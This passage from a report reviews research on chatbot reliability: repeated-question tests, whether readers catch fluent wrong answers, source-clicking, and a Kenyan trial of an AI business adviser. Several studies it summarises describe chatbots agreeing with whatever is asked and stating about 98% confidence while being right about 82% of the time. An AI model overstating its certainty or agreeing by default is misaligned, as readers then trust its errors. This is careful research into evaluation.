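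A coin is a generous comparison here, because ChatGPT answered "true" far more often than "false". It judged only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses correctly in 2025. Let $s$ be the share of hypotheses that the articles supported and $a$ the model's accuracy on those. Then

$$0.80 = s\,a + (1-s)\times 0.164.$$

Since $a$ can't exceed 1, $s$ must be at least 0.76. A program that answered "true" to everything would therefore have scored at least 76%. Measured against that program instead of a coin, ChatGPT's corrected score falls to

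$$\frac{0.80-0.76}{1-0.76}\approx 0.17,$$

and it would be lower still if the articles supported more than 76% of the hypotheses. Cicek and colleagues refer to their 60% as Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, but kappa takes into account how often each side answers "true". Calculated that way, it could be no higher than about 0.23.

ChatGPT's tendency to answer "true" may also explain why its scores varied by type of hypothesis. It averaged 9.3 out of ten on mediation hypotheses (one thing affects another through a third), 8.2 on simple effects and 7.4 on moderation hypotheses (the effect depends on some condition). The researchers conclude that it struggles with conditional reasoning, but a model that nearly always answers "true" would produce the same pattern if the articles supported fewer of the moderation hypotheses.

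Rewording the questions would have helped separate these explanations. A manager could ask whether emotional advertising increases people's intention to buy, then ask in a new conversation whether it reduces it. Two answers of "yes" would show that the chatbot agrees with whatever it is given. The study only repeated identical prompts, so it did not test whether answers stayed consistent when the wording changed.

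The published findings are an imperfect standard of truth, as Cicek and colleagues acknowledge. A study can fail to support a true hypothesis because its sample was too small, or support a false one by chance. Some of ChatGPT's "wrong" answers may therefore have been right, especially on the unsupported hypotheses. This affects the accuracy figures but not the consistency figures, since a hypothesis can't be both true and false. Checking consistency doesn't require a reference answer, so it is one of the few checks a non-expert can do unaided.

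Both models were also free versions, and GPT-5 mini was a small one. OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so the percentages reflect how older models performed rather than how current ones do. Cicek reports comparable results from other AI tools, but the paper covers only ChatGPT.

### Ten weeks of daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun a longer test of current chatbots, the Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported on the earlier trial that gave it reason to do this. Several models had repeated misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, even after the charity's own fact-checkers had written about them.

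The benchmark's first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in autumn 2026. The title refers to answers that can be right or wrong depending on the day a user asks. For ten weeks, the team put the same questions to leading models every day. Staff then marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand against answers they had prepared. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

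The team used five criteria:

- **Factuality:** the claims are accurate and reflect the evidence.
- **Transparency:** the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** the information is current, and the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be out of date.
- **Consistency:** the answer stays materially the same over time and when the question is asked in different ways.
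- **Civic responsibility:** answers on democratically important questions are balanced and do not spread misinformation.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably. None repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. In a few cases their answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

Some chatbots also presented old information as current, or missed changes to a policy or figure. Several gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones. Such an answer could easily mislead a sole trader in Glasgow, because Scotland sets its own income tax rates on business profits.

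A chatbot can fail in either of these ways and still be consistent. It would be consistent if it gave the English rule every day for ten weeks, or if it kept quoting an old figure after the government had changed it, although in the second case it should have changed its answer. Full Fact therefore needs the separate criteria for factuality and timeliness to interpret the consistency criterion.

Asking a chatbot the same question every day can detect changes that asking ten times in a row would miss, such as a model update or a new page in the search results, but the results are harder to interpret. If a chatbot is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, the company may have fixed the problem, or the answers may vary randomly. Asking for several weeks helps to tell the two apart.

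The first report has only 22 marked questions, so it is better evidence of what kinds of error occur than of how often they do. Full Fact promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish the results in full, and it plans further reports over the coming year.

### Easy questions, right every time

The hypotheses were hard to judge and some of Full Fact's questions were contested, but *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models repeatedly on questions that most people find easy. In one example, the model sees a picture and must count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four closely related versions, and a model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly on repeated attempts.

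Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, tested 18 models. The five best did very differently under different rules:

| Rule | Score of the five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in repeated tries | 100% |
| Right on every version and every try | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first under the strictest rule, in which a single wrong answer fails a whole family of questions, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. It passed 92.4% of families, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Rojas concludes that even the best model fails roughly one in thirteen easy questions, but that figure is the share of families it failed, not of individual questions. The gap between the strictest rule and one requiring only a single success was much larger for weaker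 models. One passed only 18.6% of families under the strictest rule, although every model in the same comparison scored at least 98.5% when one success was enough.

The best models' errors seem to be concentrated in certain families. To answer each of four versions correctly four times, a model has to be right 16 times in a row. A model with 97% accuracy and randomly scattered errors would manage that only 61% of the time ($0.97^{16}$). The five models averaged 86%, so they must have been reliable on most families and unreliable on a few. But unlike GPT-5 mini, which always got about 100 hypotheses wrong, these models could solve every family at least some of the time. Asking again would therefore expose more of their errors.

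These scores are almost certainly lower than models would get on a random selection of easy questions, so they don't measure everyday error rates. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had got it wrong in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to a human.

Much of the difficulty also comes from images. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the questions include an image and 228 are text only. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, most commonly misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). The text-only questions were 42% of the test but produced at most 27% of the wrong answers, so the models were at least about twice as likely to get a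 question wrong if it included an image. Longer reasoning also helped much less with images than with text.

The 86% therefore probably understates how consistent answers are when someone types a question about VAT. It is more relevant to someone who photographs a page of receipts and asks how many purchases it shows. The text questions also test basic skills such as arithmetic and following instructions, so a model could pass all of them and still not know the VAT threshold.

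### What a clean record proves

The number of repeats limits what any of these tests can claim. If a chatbot has a probability $e$ of getting a particular question wrong each time, and one try doesn't affect the next, the chance of $n$ correct answers in a row is $(1-e)^n$. A clean record is therefore weak evidence when $n$ is small. The third column below gives the highest error rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time:

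| Repeats | Example | Error rate a clean record can't rule out | Chance of catching an answer that is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most tests | 95% | 10% |
| 5 | HelpBench and Saturn's study | 45% | 41% |
| 10 | Cicek and colleagues | 26% | 65% |
| 70 | Ten weeks of daily questions | 4% | over 99% |
| 300 | None of the studies here | 1% | practically 100% |

If GPT-5 mini had answered ten more times, it would probably have made a mistake on some of the hypotheses it got right ten times out of ten. For larger numbers of repeats $n$, the error rate in the third column is close to $3/n$, so halving it takes twice as many answers.

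Asking a question more times also lowers any score that requires every answer to be right, just as a longer list of required elements does when an answer must include them all. Two tests that report the share of questions answered "right every time" are comparable only if they used the same number of tries per question.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) calculates a "reliability gap", which is the share of questions a model gets right on at least one variation minus the strict score. If each repeat in the 2025 hypothesis test is treated as a variation, the gap there would be 13.2 points (86.1% right at least once minus 72.9% right every time). The "at least once" score means little on true-or-false questions, because a coin tossed ten times would be right at least once 99.9% of the time. It is more informative when a lucky guess is unlikely, as with a question about the colours of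 the letters in a neon sign.

More repeats also identify more reliably which questions are hard for a model. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), 15 models answered 2,365 easy multiple-choice questions under 32 set-ups, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of solved examples. On a scale where 1 means the set-up made no difference to which questions came out as hard, results from a single set-up scored at most 0.65. The average over all 32 scored at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing. A list of failures from a single run may therefore be a poor guide to whether a chatbot is weak on VAT or on payroll.

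However, asking the same questions repeatedly can't make up for a narrow choice of questions. Even if 70 answers to each of 22 questions show a lot about those 22, they show little about the other questions people ask.

For some uses, even an error rate of 1% is too high. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compares chatbots with online services, whose engineers may aim for "five nines", meaning that the service works 99.999% of the time. By the $3/n$ rule, a chatbot would need about 300,000 correct answers without a single error to show that it is this reliable. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) offers a way to estimate very low error rates with fewer answers. It tests the method on relatively small models, using school maths problems built from templates, where software can change the numbers and work out the new answer. Tax and security questions are much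 harder to produce this way, because changing one detail can change which rule applies, and an expert would have to check the new answer.

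## Whether readers notice fluent but wrong answers

A wrong answer does harm only if someone believes it, so the damage depends on both how often the chatbot is wrong and how often readers notice. Even a 1% error rate can be too high if readers accept every error. Researchers have therefore tested readers as well as chatbots, usually by showing people a mix of right and wrong answers and recording which ones they accept.

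### Programmers and Stack Overflow

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, with 517 questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. They compared its answers with the accepted human answers and with official documentation. ChatGPT made at least one error in 52% of its answers, and 77% were wordier than necessary. More than half of the wrong answers contained a conceptual error, meaning ChatGPT had not understood the question.

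Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones for up to eight of the questions. Both answers had the same formatting, and the programmers could run code and search most of the web. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and failed to recognise a wrong answer 39% of the time. When asked why they had missed errors, seven mentioned the logical, thorough and easy-to-read explanations, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. They seem to have found ChatGPT's writing easier to recognise than its mistakes, as they correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time.

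About 77% of the ChatGPT answers the programmers preferred were wrong, but about 63% would have been wrong if they had chosen at random, because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly. The 39% figure is imprecise, since it comes from only 56 pairs of ratings and could easily be more than ten points off. It may also be too low for non-experts, because these participants knew how to program, had tools for checking, and were told to look for errors.

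The 52% error rate is for a model from 2023, and current models would almost certainly do much better. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, looked for test questions among those that chatbots had failed in an earlier public comparison, and found that current models could answer most of them. The share of errors that readers miss, 39%, depends on the reader as well as the model, so it may not fall as fast. If 52 of 100 answers are wrong and the reader misses 39% of the errors, about 20 go unnoticed. If a better model gets only 10 wrong, but its errors are subtler and the reader misses 80% of them, 8 go unnoticed. The reader is better off, but by less than the drop from 52 errors to 10 suggests.

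### The model's confidence and the reader's

Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual share of correct answers. Someone who is 80% sure of each of 100 answers is well calibrated if about 80 of them are right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the calibration of three models with that of people reading their answers:

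1. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and read off the probability it assigned to each option. The most probable option was its answer, and that probability was its confidence. For trivia questions without options, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".
2. They had the model write an explanation of its answer.
3. A participant read the question and the explanation, without seeing the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

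The main experiments had 301 participants, who each judged 40 answers. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted the answers into bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share that was right:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in band $m$ and $N$ is the total. They also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Pure guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

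| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, reader | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, reader, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination, reader | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination, reader, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

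Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities were a much better guide to which answers were right, but the explanations didn't convey that information. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers than those who didn't.

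The calibration errors need to be interpreted more cautiously than the discrimination scores. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. GPT-4o got 85% right on a larger sample of 5,000 trivia questions. A reader who expected that level of accuracy would have looked overconfident in the experiment, but might be about right in ordinary use. The discrimination scores avoid this problem because they only compare right answers with wrong ones.

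### Longer explanations and honest wording

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations without changing the answers. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest used about nine words to give only the answer and the model's level of confidence. Readers were most confident in the long explanations and least confident in the nine-word ones, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest, a difference small enough to be chance.

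Chatbots tend to give long answers, as they did in the CitizenQuery-UK test, and those in the 2026 Which? test scored higher for clarity than for accuracy. Length and clarity probably make readers more confident in the answers than their accuracy justifies.

The explanations in this second experiment began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, for example, "I am not sure" counted as a match when the model's confidence was 65% or lower. In these ratings, readers' calibration and discrimination improved for all three models.

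That result is simulated, because no participant used a chatbot whose wording was always honest. The researchers also picked the cut-off points that gave the best results. Discrimination for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.65 over all the cut-offs they tried, still better than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations. Unlike the general warnings on MyCity and GOV.UK Chat, this kind of wording helps readers see which answers to doubt.

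Asking a current chatbot how sure it is may not help much. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its answers had a stated confidence between 90% and 100%, so even a reader who adjusted for the overconfidence would have little indication of which ones to check. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more and was closer to its actual accuracy.

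### A model alone and people using it

On the multiple-choice questions, participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments also chose their own answer after reading the model's. Those who used GPT-3.5 got 51% right, while the model alone got 52%. With PaLM 2, the figures were 45% and 47%. Across both models, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

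Honest wording did not improve these scores. It helped readers tell when to doubt an answer, but they still didn't know the right one. Honest wording would probably be more useful outside the experiment, where someone who doubts an answer about payroll tax can phone an accountant.

The clearest comparison of this kind comes from a randomised trial led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford. People read descriptions of a medical problem and used a chatbot to decide what might be wrong and what care to seek. The models did far better when given the descriptions directly than people did with the models' help, and those people did no better than a control group using their usual methods, such as web searches. Users often left out details that the model needed, and they did not always pick out the right suggestion when it appeared. The same could easily happen with business questions, since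 an owner who doesn't know that savings interest counts towards an income limit won't think to mention it.

### Financial advice and shopping

The closest financial study, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), tested 64 people in a laboratory with chatbots acting as investment advisers. Participants seemed insensitive to the quality of the advice. They trusted an extroverted adviser more and were more satisfied with it, even though it gave worse advice.

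Yazan and colleagues found a similar effect with factual questions. They gave 199 people six difficult questions and a chatbot whose first answer was wrong half the time. One question asked which global investment firm had recently committed $5 billion to a fund for India. No firm had, but the wrong answer named BlackRock. About half the participants got a neutral chatbot, and the rest got a warm one that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often. The evidence is modest, because this effect was barely statistically significant and the warm style did not significantly change how many questions people got right.

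People choosing consumer products made the same kind of mistake in a large randomised experiment, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). Those who used a search tool based on a language model finished faster than those who used ordinary search and chose about as accurately when the tool's information was reliable, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a further test, highlighting the text according to the model's confidence substantially increased how often people spotted errors. This supports Steyvers and colleagues' simulation with evidence from people who saw the highlighting.

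### How users say they spot errors

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of ChatGPT (*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*). About two thirds of the users said they had experienced a hallucination. Of these, 58% said they recognised it by the poor quality of the content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. One wrote that the answers "contradicted common sense", and another that they were inconsistent.

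These methods work for errors that look wrong to the reader. Someone who has never heard of the rule on holiday schedules or hybrid clouds can't use common sense to spot a wrong answer about either. A survey can't show how many errors people missed, because people can only report the ones they noticed.

In the same survey, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. Many checked more when more was at stake, which is reasonable as long as they can judge the stakes. Others checked only when an answer seemed odd, so they would miss a wrong answer that was fluent. One participant explained, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me".

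The 38% is also hard to take literally, because Ryser and colleagues noticed that some people who said they always checked admitted accepting ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. Most users who had experienced hallucinations said their trust had not changed (49%) or had dropped slightly (20%), while 31% reported a significant drop. A few in the last group seem to have lost trust only when they saw the example in the survey.

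### How often people open the links

The companies whose tools Which? tested mostly advised users to check the answers, and the obvious way to do that is to open the sources. Browsing records suggest that people rarely do this in everyday searches. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and they clicked on a source cited in it on only 1% of visits to those pages.

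Some people may have checked in other ways. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to those without. These differences remained when the researchers accounted for the type of query and each person's habits, but the overviews didn't necessarily cause them.

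The 1% is an imperfect measure of carelessness. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources in each overview, and they collected the pages in April, so some of the overviews may not have been there in March. Many searches, such as looking up an actor's age, also don't need checking, and the study didn't separate them from searches where an error matters more, such as questions about tax.

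People check more in experiments, where they know that accuracy matters. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The click rate was highest with ChatGPT, at about 12%. The students were still satisfied with most of the systems, typically scoring them above 4 out of 5. In a larger experiment with 308 US adults, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) put three links under some of the answers. People opened at least one link for 26% of those answers, but 189 people never opened any, and 45 opened at least one every time.

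Yazan and colleagues found the same split between people. They provided a web search button next to the chatbot and tracked the pages that participants opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether people checked did not depend on whether the chatbot's answer was right. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, even though they had more need to.

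Only 1% of the ordinary pages they opened came from the chatbot's own links, so they did most of their checking through new searches. Counting clicks on citations would have missed nearly all of that checking.

### Whether checking helps

Links do seem to help somewhat. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues decided at random whether an answer came with sources, an explanation, both or neither, and whether it was right. The questions had two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The table gives the share of people who agreed with the chatbot:

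| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| An explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

An explanation made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot. The wrong answers were therefore usually the more plausible ones, which makes the differences between the rows more informative than the high rates of agreement.

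When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to open links, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. Most people who opened a source still ended up with the chatbot's wrong answer, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

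People also overlooked evidence in the answer itself. In the Brazil example, the chatbot answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which means Brazil has about half the continent's people. Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves in this way. People still accepted them 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the wrong explanations that were consistent.

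Sources can also reassure people who don't read them. When a chatbot gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. But *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often a chatbot cited sources did not predict whether its answers were accurate or grounded.

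Doing a new search did not clearly help people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. Those who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, while those who consulted other AI tools were more accurate. But the researchers had built the questions around web pages that disagreed, and they used the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. Ordinary search should work better for facts stated on an official website, such as a filing deadline.

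People who generally used other AI tools scored higher, but the same person did no better on the questions where they used those tools more. The higher scores therefore do not prove that a second chatbot helps, because these people may simply have been better at judging answers. Soliman and colleagues also found that models share many wrong answers, so a second chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake.

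### Readers who doubt too much

Some readers have the opposite problem and reject correct answers. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, 20% of people rejected a right answer even when it came with an explanation and sources, and 33% did when it came with neither. In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were better at rejecting wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, and they scored slightly lower overall.

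Doubting a chatbot's answers does more harm when the chatbot is more accurate. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 two-option questions right, and readers behave as they did in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment when they saw both an explanation and sources. They would keep about 72 of the 90 right answers and correct about 2 of the 10 wrong ones, ending with 74 right, while someone who accepted every answer would get 90. Real readers would probably do better than 74, because the experiment's questions were chosen to mislead participants. But doubting answers at random catches few errors and makes an accurate chatbot less useful.

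Knowledge of chatbots helped without this drawback. Yazan and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt". Those who knew more of the terms did better when the chatbot was wrong and, within the margin of error, no worse when it was right. They did not check the chatbot's answers more often, so they may have been better at weighing what they found.

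A chatbot can also correct a false belief that the reader already holds. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) found that conversations with language models could correct financial misconceptions, which can lead to costly mistakes such as panic selling, but only when the researchers instructed the model to correct them. Models told only to discuss the misconception did no better than people reflecting on their own, and undirected conversations could strengthen it. The correction was also much weaker when the model pitched its answers below the person's level of financial knowledge. Someone unaware of a misconception is unlikely to ask for a correction, so an ordinary conversation may not have the same benefit.

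## AI business advice to small firms in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave half of a group of Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser and tracked everyone's revenue and profit. They wanted to find out what happens when people act on a chatbot's advice, which depends on the advice they choose to follow as well as on its accuracy. They did not grade the adviser's answers for accuracy. The journal Management Science published the final version in 2026 as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, with slightly different figures.

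### Who took part and what they received

The researchers recruited people in 2023 through a Facebook advertisement that offered a paid survey and did not mention AI. To stay in the study, participants had to run a business, complete three surveys over about three months, pass an attention check and report plausible figures. For example, the researchers excluded people who reported profits higher than their revenue.

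That left 640 entrepreneurs, most of whom farmed or sold food or clothes. Their median age was 26 and their median monthly profit was about $90. Most had been in business for a year or less, 64% had no employees, and just over half had finished college.

The researchers sorted the entrepreneurs into eight groups by gender and past performance, then randomly chose who in each group got the assistant. The 322 people with the assistant and the 318 without it had a similar mix of strong and weak businesses.

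The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4, which people messaged on WhatsApp. It had no current information. Before users started, the researchers warned them that the advice might be "incorrect or bad". The assistant was instructed to find out about the business, give three to five practical suggestions in simple English, and avoid costly solutions. Users could type a number for more detail on a suggestion. When the owner of a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus asked how to get ahead of the competition, the assistant suggested a distinctive menu, better service, a loyalty scheme, community events and cleanliness.

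The control group received business guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Earlier research had found that such guides make almost no difference, and hardly anyone mentioned them afterwards. The guides served as a placebo because both groups received some help and regular reminders to use it.

### Revenue and profit

In four surveys over the next two months, the entrepreneurs reported their revenue and profit for the past week and the past month. About 97% completed all four. The researchers combined the four amounts into one index:

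$$\text{index} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{x_k-\bar{x}_k}{s_k}$$

Here $x_k$ is one of the four amounts, $\bar{x}_k$ is its average and $s_k$ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between businesses. To limit the effect of a few very large values, the researchers lowered any value above the 99th percentile to the 99th percentile.

Average monthly profit among people with the assistant rose from 19,010 to 25,987 shillings, or 37%, according to the appendix to the final version of Otis and colleagues' paper. Profit in the control group also rose, by 28%, so most of the increase cannot be attributed to the assistant. The remaining difference is small compared with the variation between businesses.

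These are the estimated effects of access to the assistant in the 2024 version:

| Businesses | Effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No clear change |
| Below the median before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Above the median before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | +15% |
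| Difference between the two halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | – |

In the final version, the loss is nearly 10% and the gain is over 15%. The average result doesn't rule out an overall effect from the assistant, because the interval runs from roughly a 5% loss to a 14% gain.

The loss is better established than the gain. After a correction for testing several effects at once, the p-values were 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain, and the usual cutoff is 0.05. When the researchers capped the amounts at the 95th percentile instead, the gain fell to 0.10 while the loss remained. The gain therefore depends partly on a few very good results.

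Both results are weaker on another scale. The researchers had registered four versions of the index in advance, two of them on a scale close to a logarithm, which measures proportional changes. On that scale, neither the loss, the gain, nor the difference between them was statistically significant. Otis and colleagues reject these two versions because about 1% of reports were zero, and the scale turns zeros into extreme values. The objection is reasonable, but the result would be more secure if all four versions gave similar results.

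The 2024 calculations appear to express both groups' results as percentages of the whole sample's average earnings. They convert an effect of 0.092 to a loss of 8.09% of monthly profit for the weaker businesses, and an effect of 0.176 to a gain of 15.43% for the stronger ones, which is about the same ratio. Because weaker businesses earn less than the average, their loss as a share of their own earnings was probably larger than 8%, and the stronger businesses' gain was probably smaller than 15%.

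### Similar questions, different choices

The researchers had access to every message and looked for where the weaker and stronger businesses diverged. They found little difference in the questions. Owners of weaker businesses sent a median of nine messages and owners of stronger ones sent eight, on similar topics. A program that classified the senders' businesses as weak or strong from their messages was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

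The advice was also similar. Owners in both halves received a median of 15 suggestions, and the same kind of program could not distinguish the two sets of advice. These tests could have missed a subtle difference in quality, because no expert rated how well each suggestion suited the business.

Owners acted on the assistant's advice. They were about three percentage points more likely to use a word when describing recent changes to their business if it had appeared in that advice, even after the researchers accounted for words in the owners' questions.

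The clearest differences were in how owners described the changes they had made. Among weaker businesses, 41% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Access did not clearly change the share among stronger businesses, but owners with access used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which the researchers take as a sign of more specific changes. One owner began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another began using solar power during blackouts.

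Otis and colleagues conclude that the stronger owners were better at choosing suggestions that suited them. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, their article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, states this more firmly and attributes the split between stronger and weaker owners to human judgement, but the evidence doesn't quite support that confidence.

Discounts and advertising can't be harmful in themselves, because the stronger businesses in the control group mentioned them more often (55%) than the weaker ones (41%). The 12-point increase also seems too small to explain the whole loss. If only those extra owners lost money, each would have had to lose about two thirds of their income to lower the group's average by 8%. Some owners may have cut prices without mentioning it, or cut them more deeply, but other changes probably mattered too.

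Money, as well as judgement, could explain part of the pattern. An owner without savings can lower prices but may not be able to buy gaming accessories to rent out. The trial can't separate these explanations because the researchers randomised access to the assistant, but not which suggestions people followed. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues had instead suggested that the losses came from weaker owners asking for help with harder tasks.

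### Advice that is true but wrong for the firm

One published conversation is with a milk seller whose business was in the weaker half. The seller's supplier had raised its price, the seller had then raised prices too, and customers were leaving. The assistant gave five suggestions, and the seller asked for more about flexible pricing. The assistant then proposed several options, including bulk discounts, payment plans and occasional "buy one get one free" offers. It had not asked what the milk cost or what the seller charged, although it had been instructed to learn about the business.

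A two-for-one offer halves the price, so the seller loses money on every litre if the normal price is less than twice the cost. A trader whose supplier has just raised prices is unlikely to have a large enough margin to avoid this. A fact-checker would still find little to object to, because such offers do attract customers.

A smaller discount can also help one business and hurt another. Suppose two shops each sell 100 items at 100 shillings, and both cut the price by 10%. In both, sales then rise by 30%:

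| | Shop where an item costs 50 shillings | Shop where an item costs 80 shillings |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before the discount | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Profit after the discount | 5,200 | 1,300 |
| Extra sales needed to keep profit the same | 25% | 100% |

If $m$ is the profit on each item as a share of the price and $d$ is the discount, sales have to rise by

$$\frac{d}{m-d}$$

just to keep profit where it was. The statement "a discount will bring in more customers" is true for both shops, and an accuracy test would give it full marks both times. The second shop still loses a third of its profit.

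The assistant left out a question about costs, and the owner needed the answer to judge the advice. This is closer to an omission than to the fluent errors that readers miss.

Earnings reflect whether the advice suited the business and whether the owner understood it and carried it out well. But they don't reveal which answer was harmful. They also take months to collect and vary so much that even a sample of 640 businesses gave only a rough estimate. An accuracy test is much quicker to repeat when a new model comes out.

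### How far the result applies

The people in the trial were young, fairly well educated, and willing to complete several surveys. A long-established firm in another country might have better records, better access to credit, or an accountant who would stop a bad discount. The surveys also ended after two months, but an advertising campaign or a new product may take longer to pay off.

The researchers did not check the reported earnings against accounts. Owners who liked the assistant may have overstated their earnings. Those with stronger businesses were more likely to mention the assistant, sometimes with thanks, so overstatement could have inflated their gain. Misreporting is a much less plausible explanation for the weaker businesses' losses, because their owners would have had to understate their earnings after receiving a free tool.

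The estimates measure the effect of having access to the assistant rather than of using it, and about 13% of the people who had access never sent a message. Some people in the control group were already using AI. In the appendix, 36% of all participants reported using ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial, but according to the article for managers, 80% had never used any generative AI tool. These figures contradict each other, and if the appendix is correct, the trial partly compares a specially prepared assistant with ordinary ChatGPT. Otis and colleagues found no clear difference in the effect between frequent ChatGPT users and everyone else, or between men and women.

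### Other evidence on AI advice

In Kenya, AI widened the gap between weaker and stronger performers, the reverse of what earlier experiments had found. Otis and colleagues list five experiments in which AI narrowed the gap, covering writing, programming, customer support, creative stories, and product design combined with data analysis. Participants in those experiments had a set task and could often use the output almost unchanged, whereas a business owner has to choose the problem as well as the solution.

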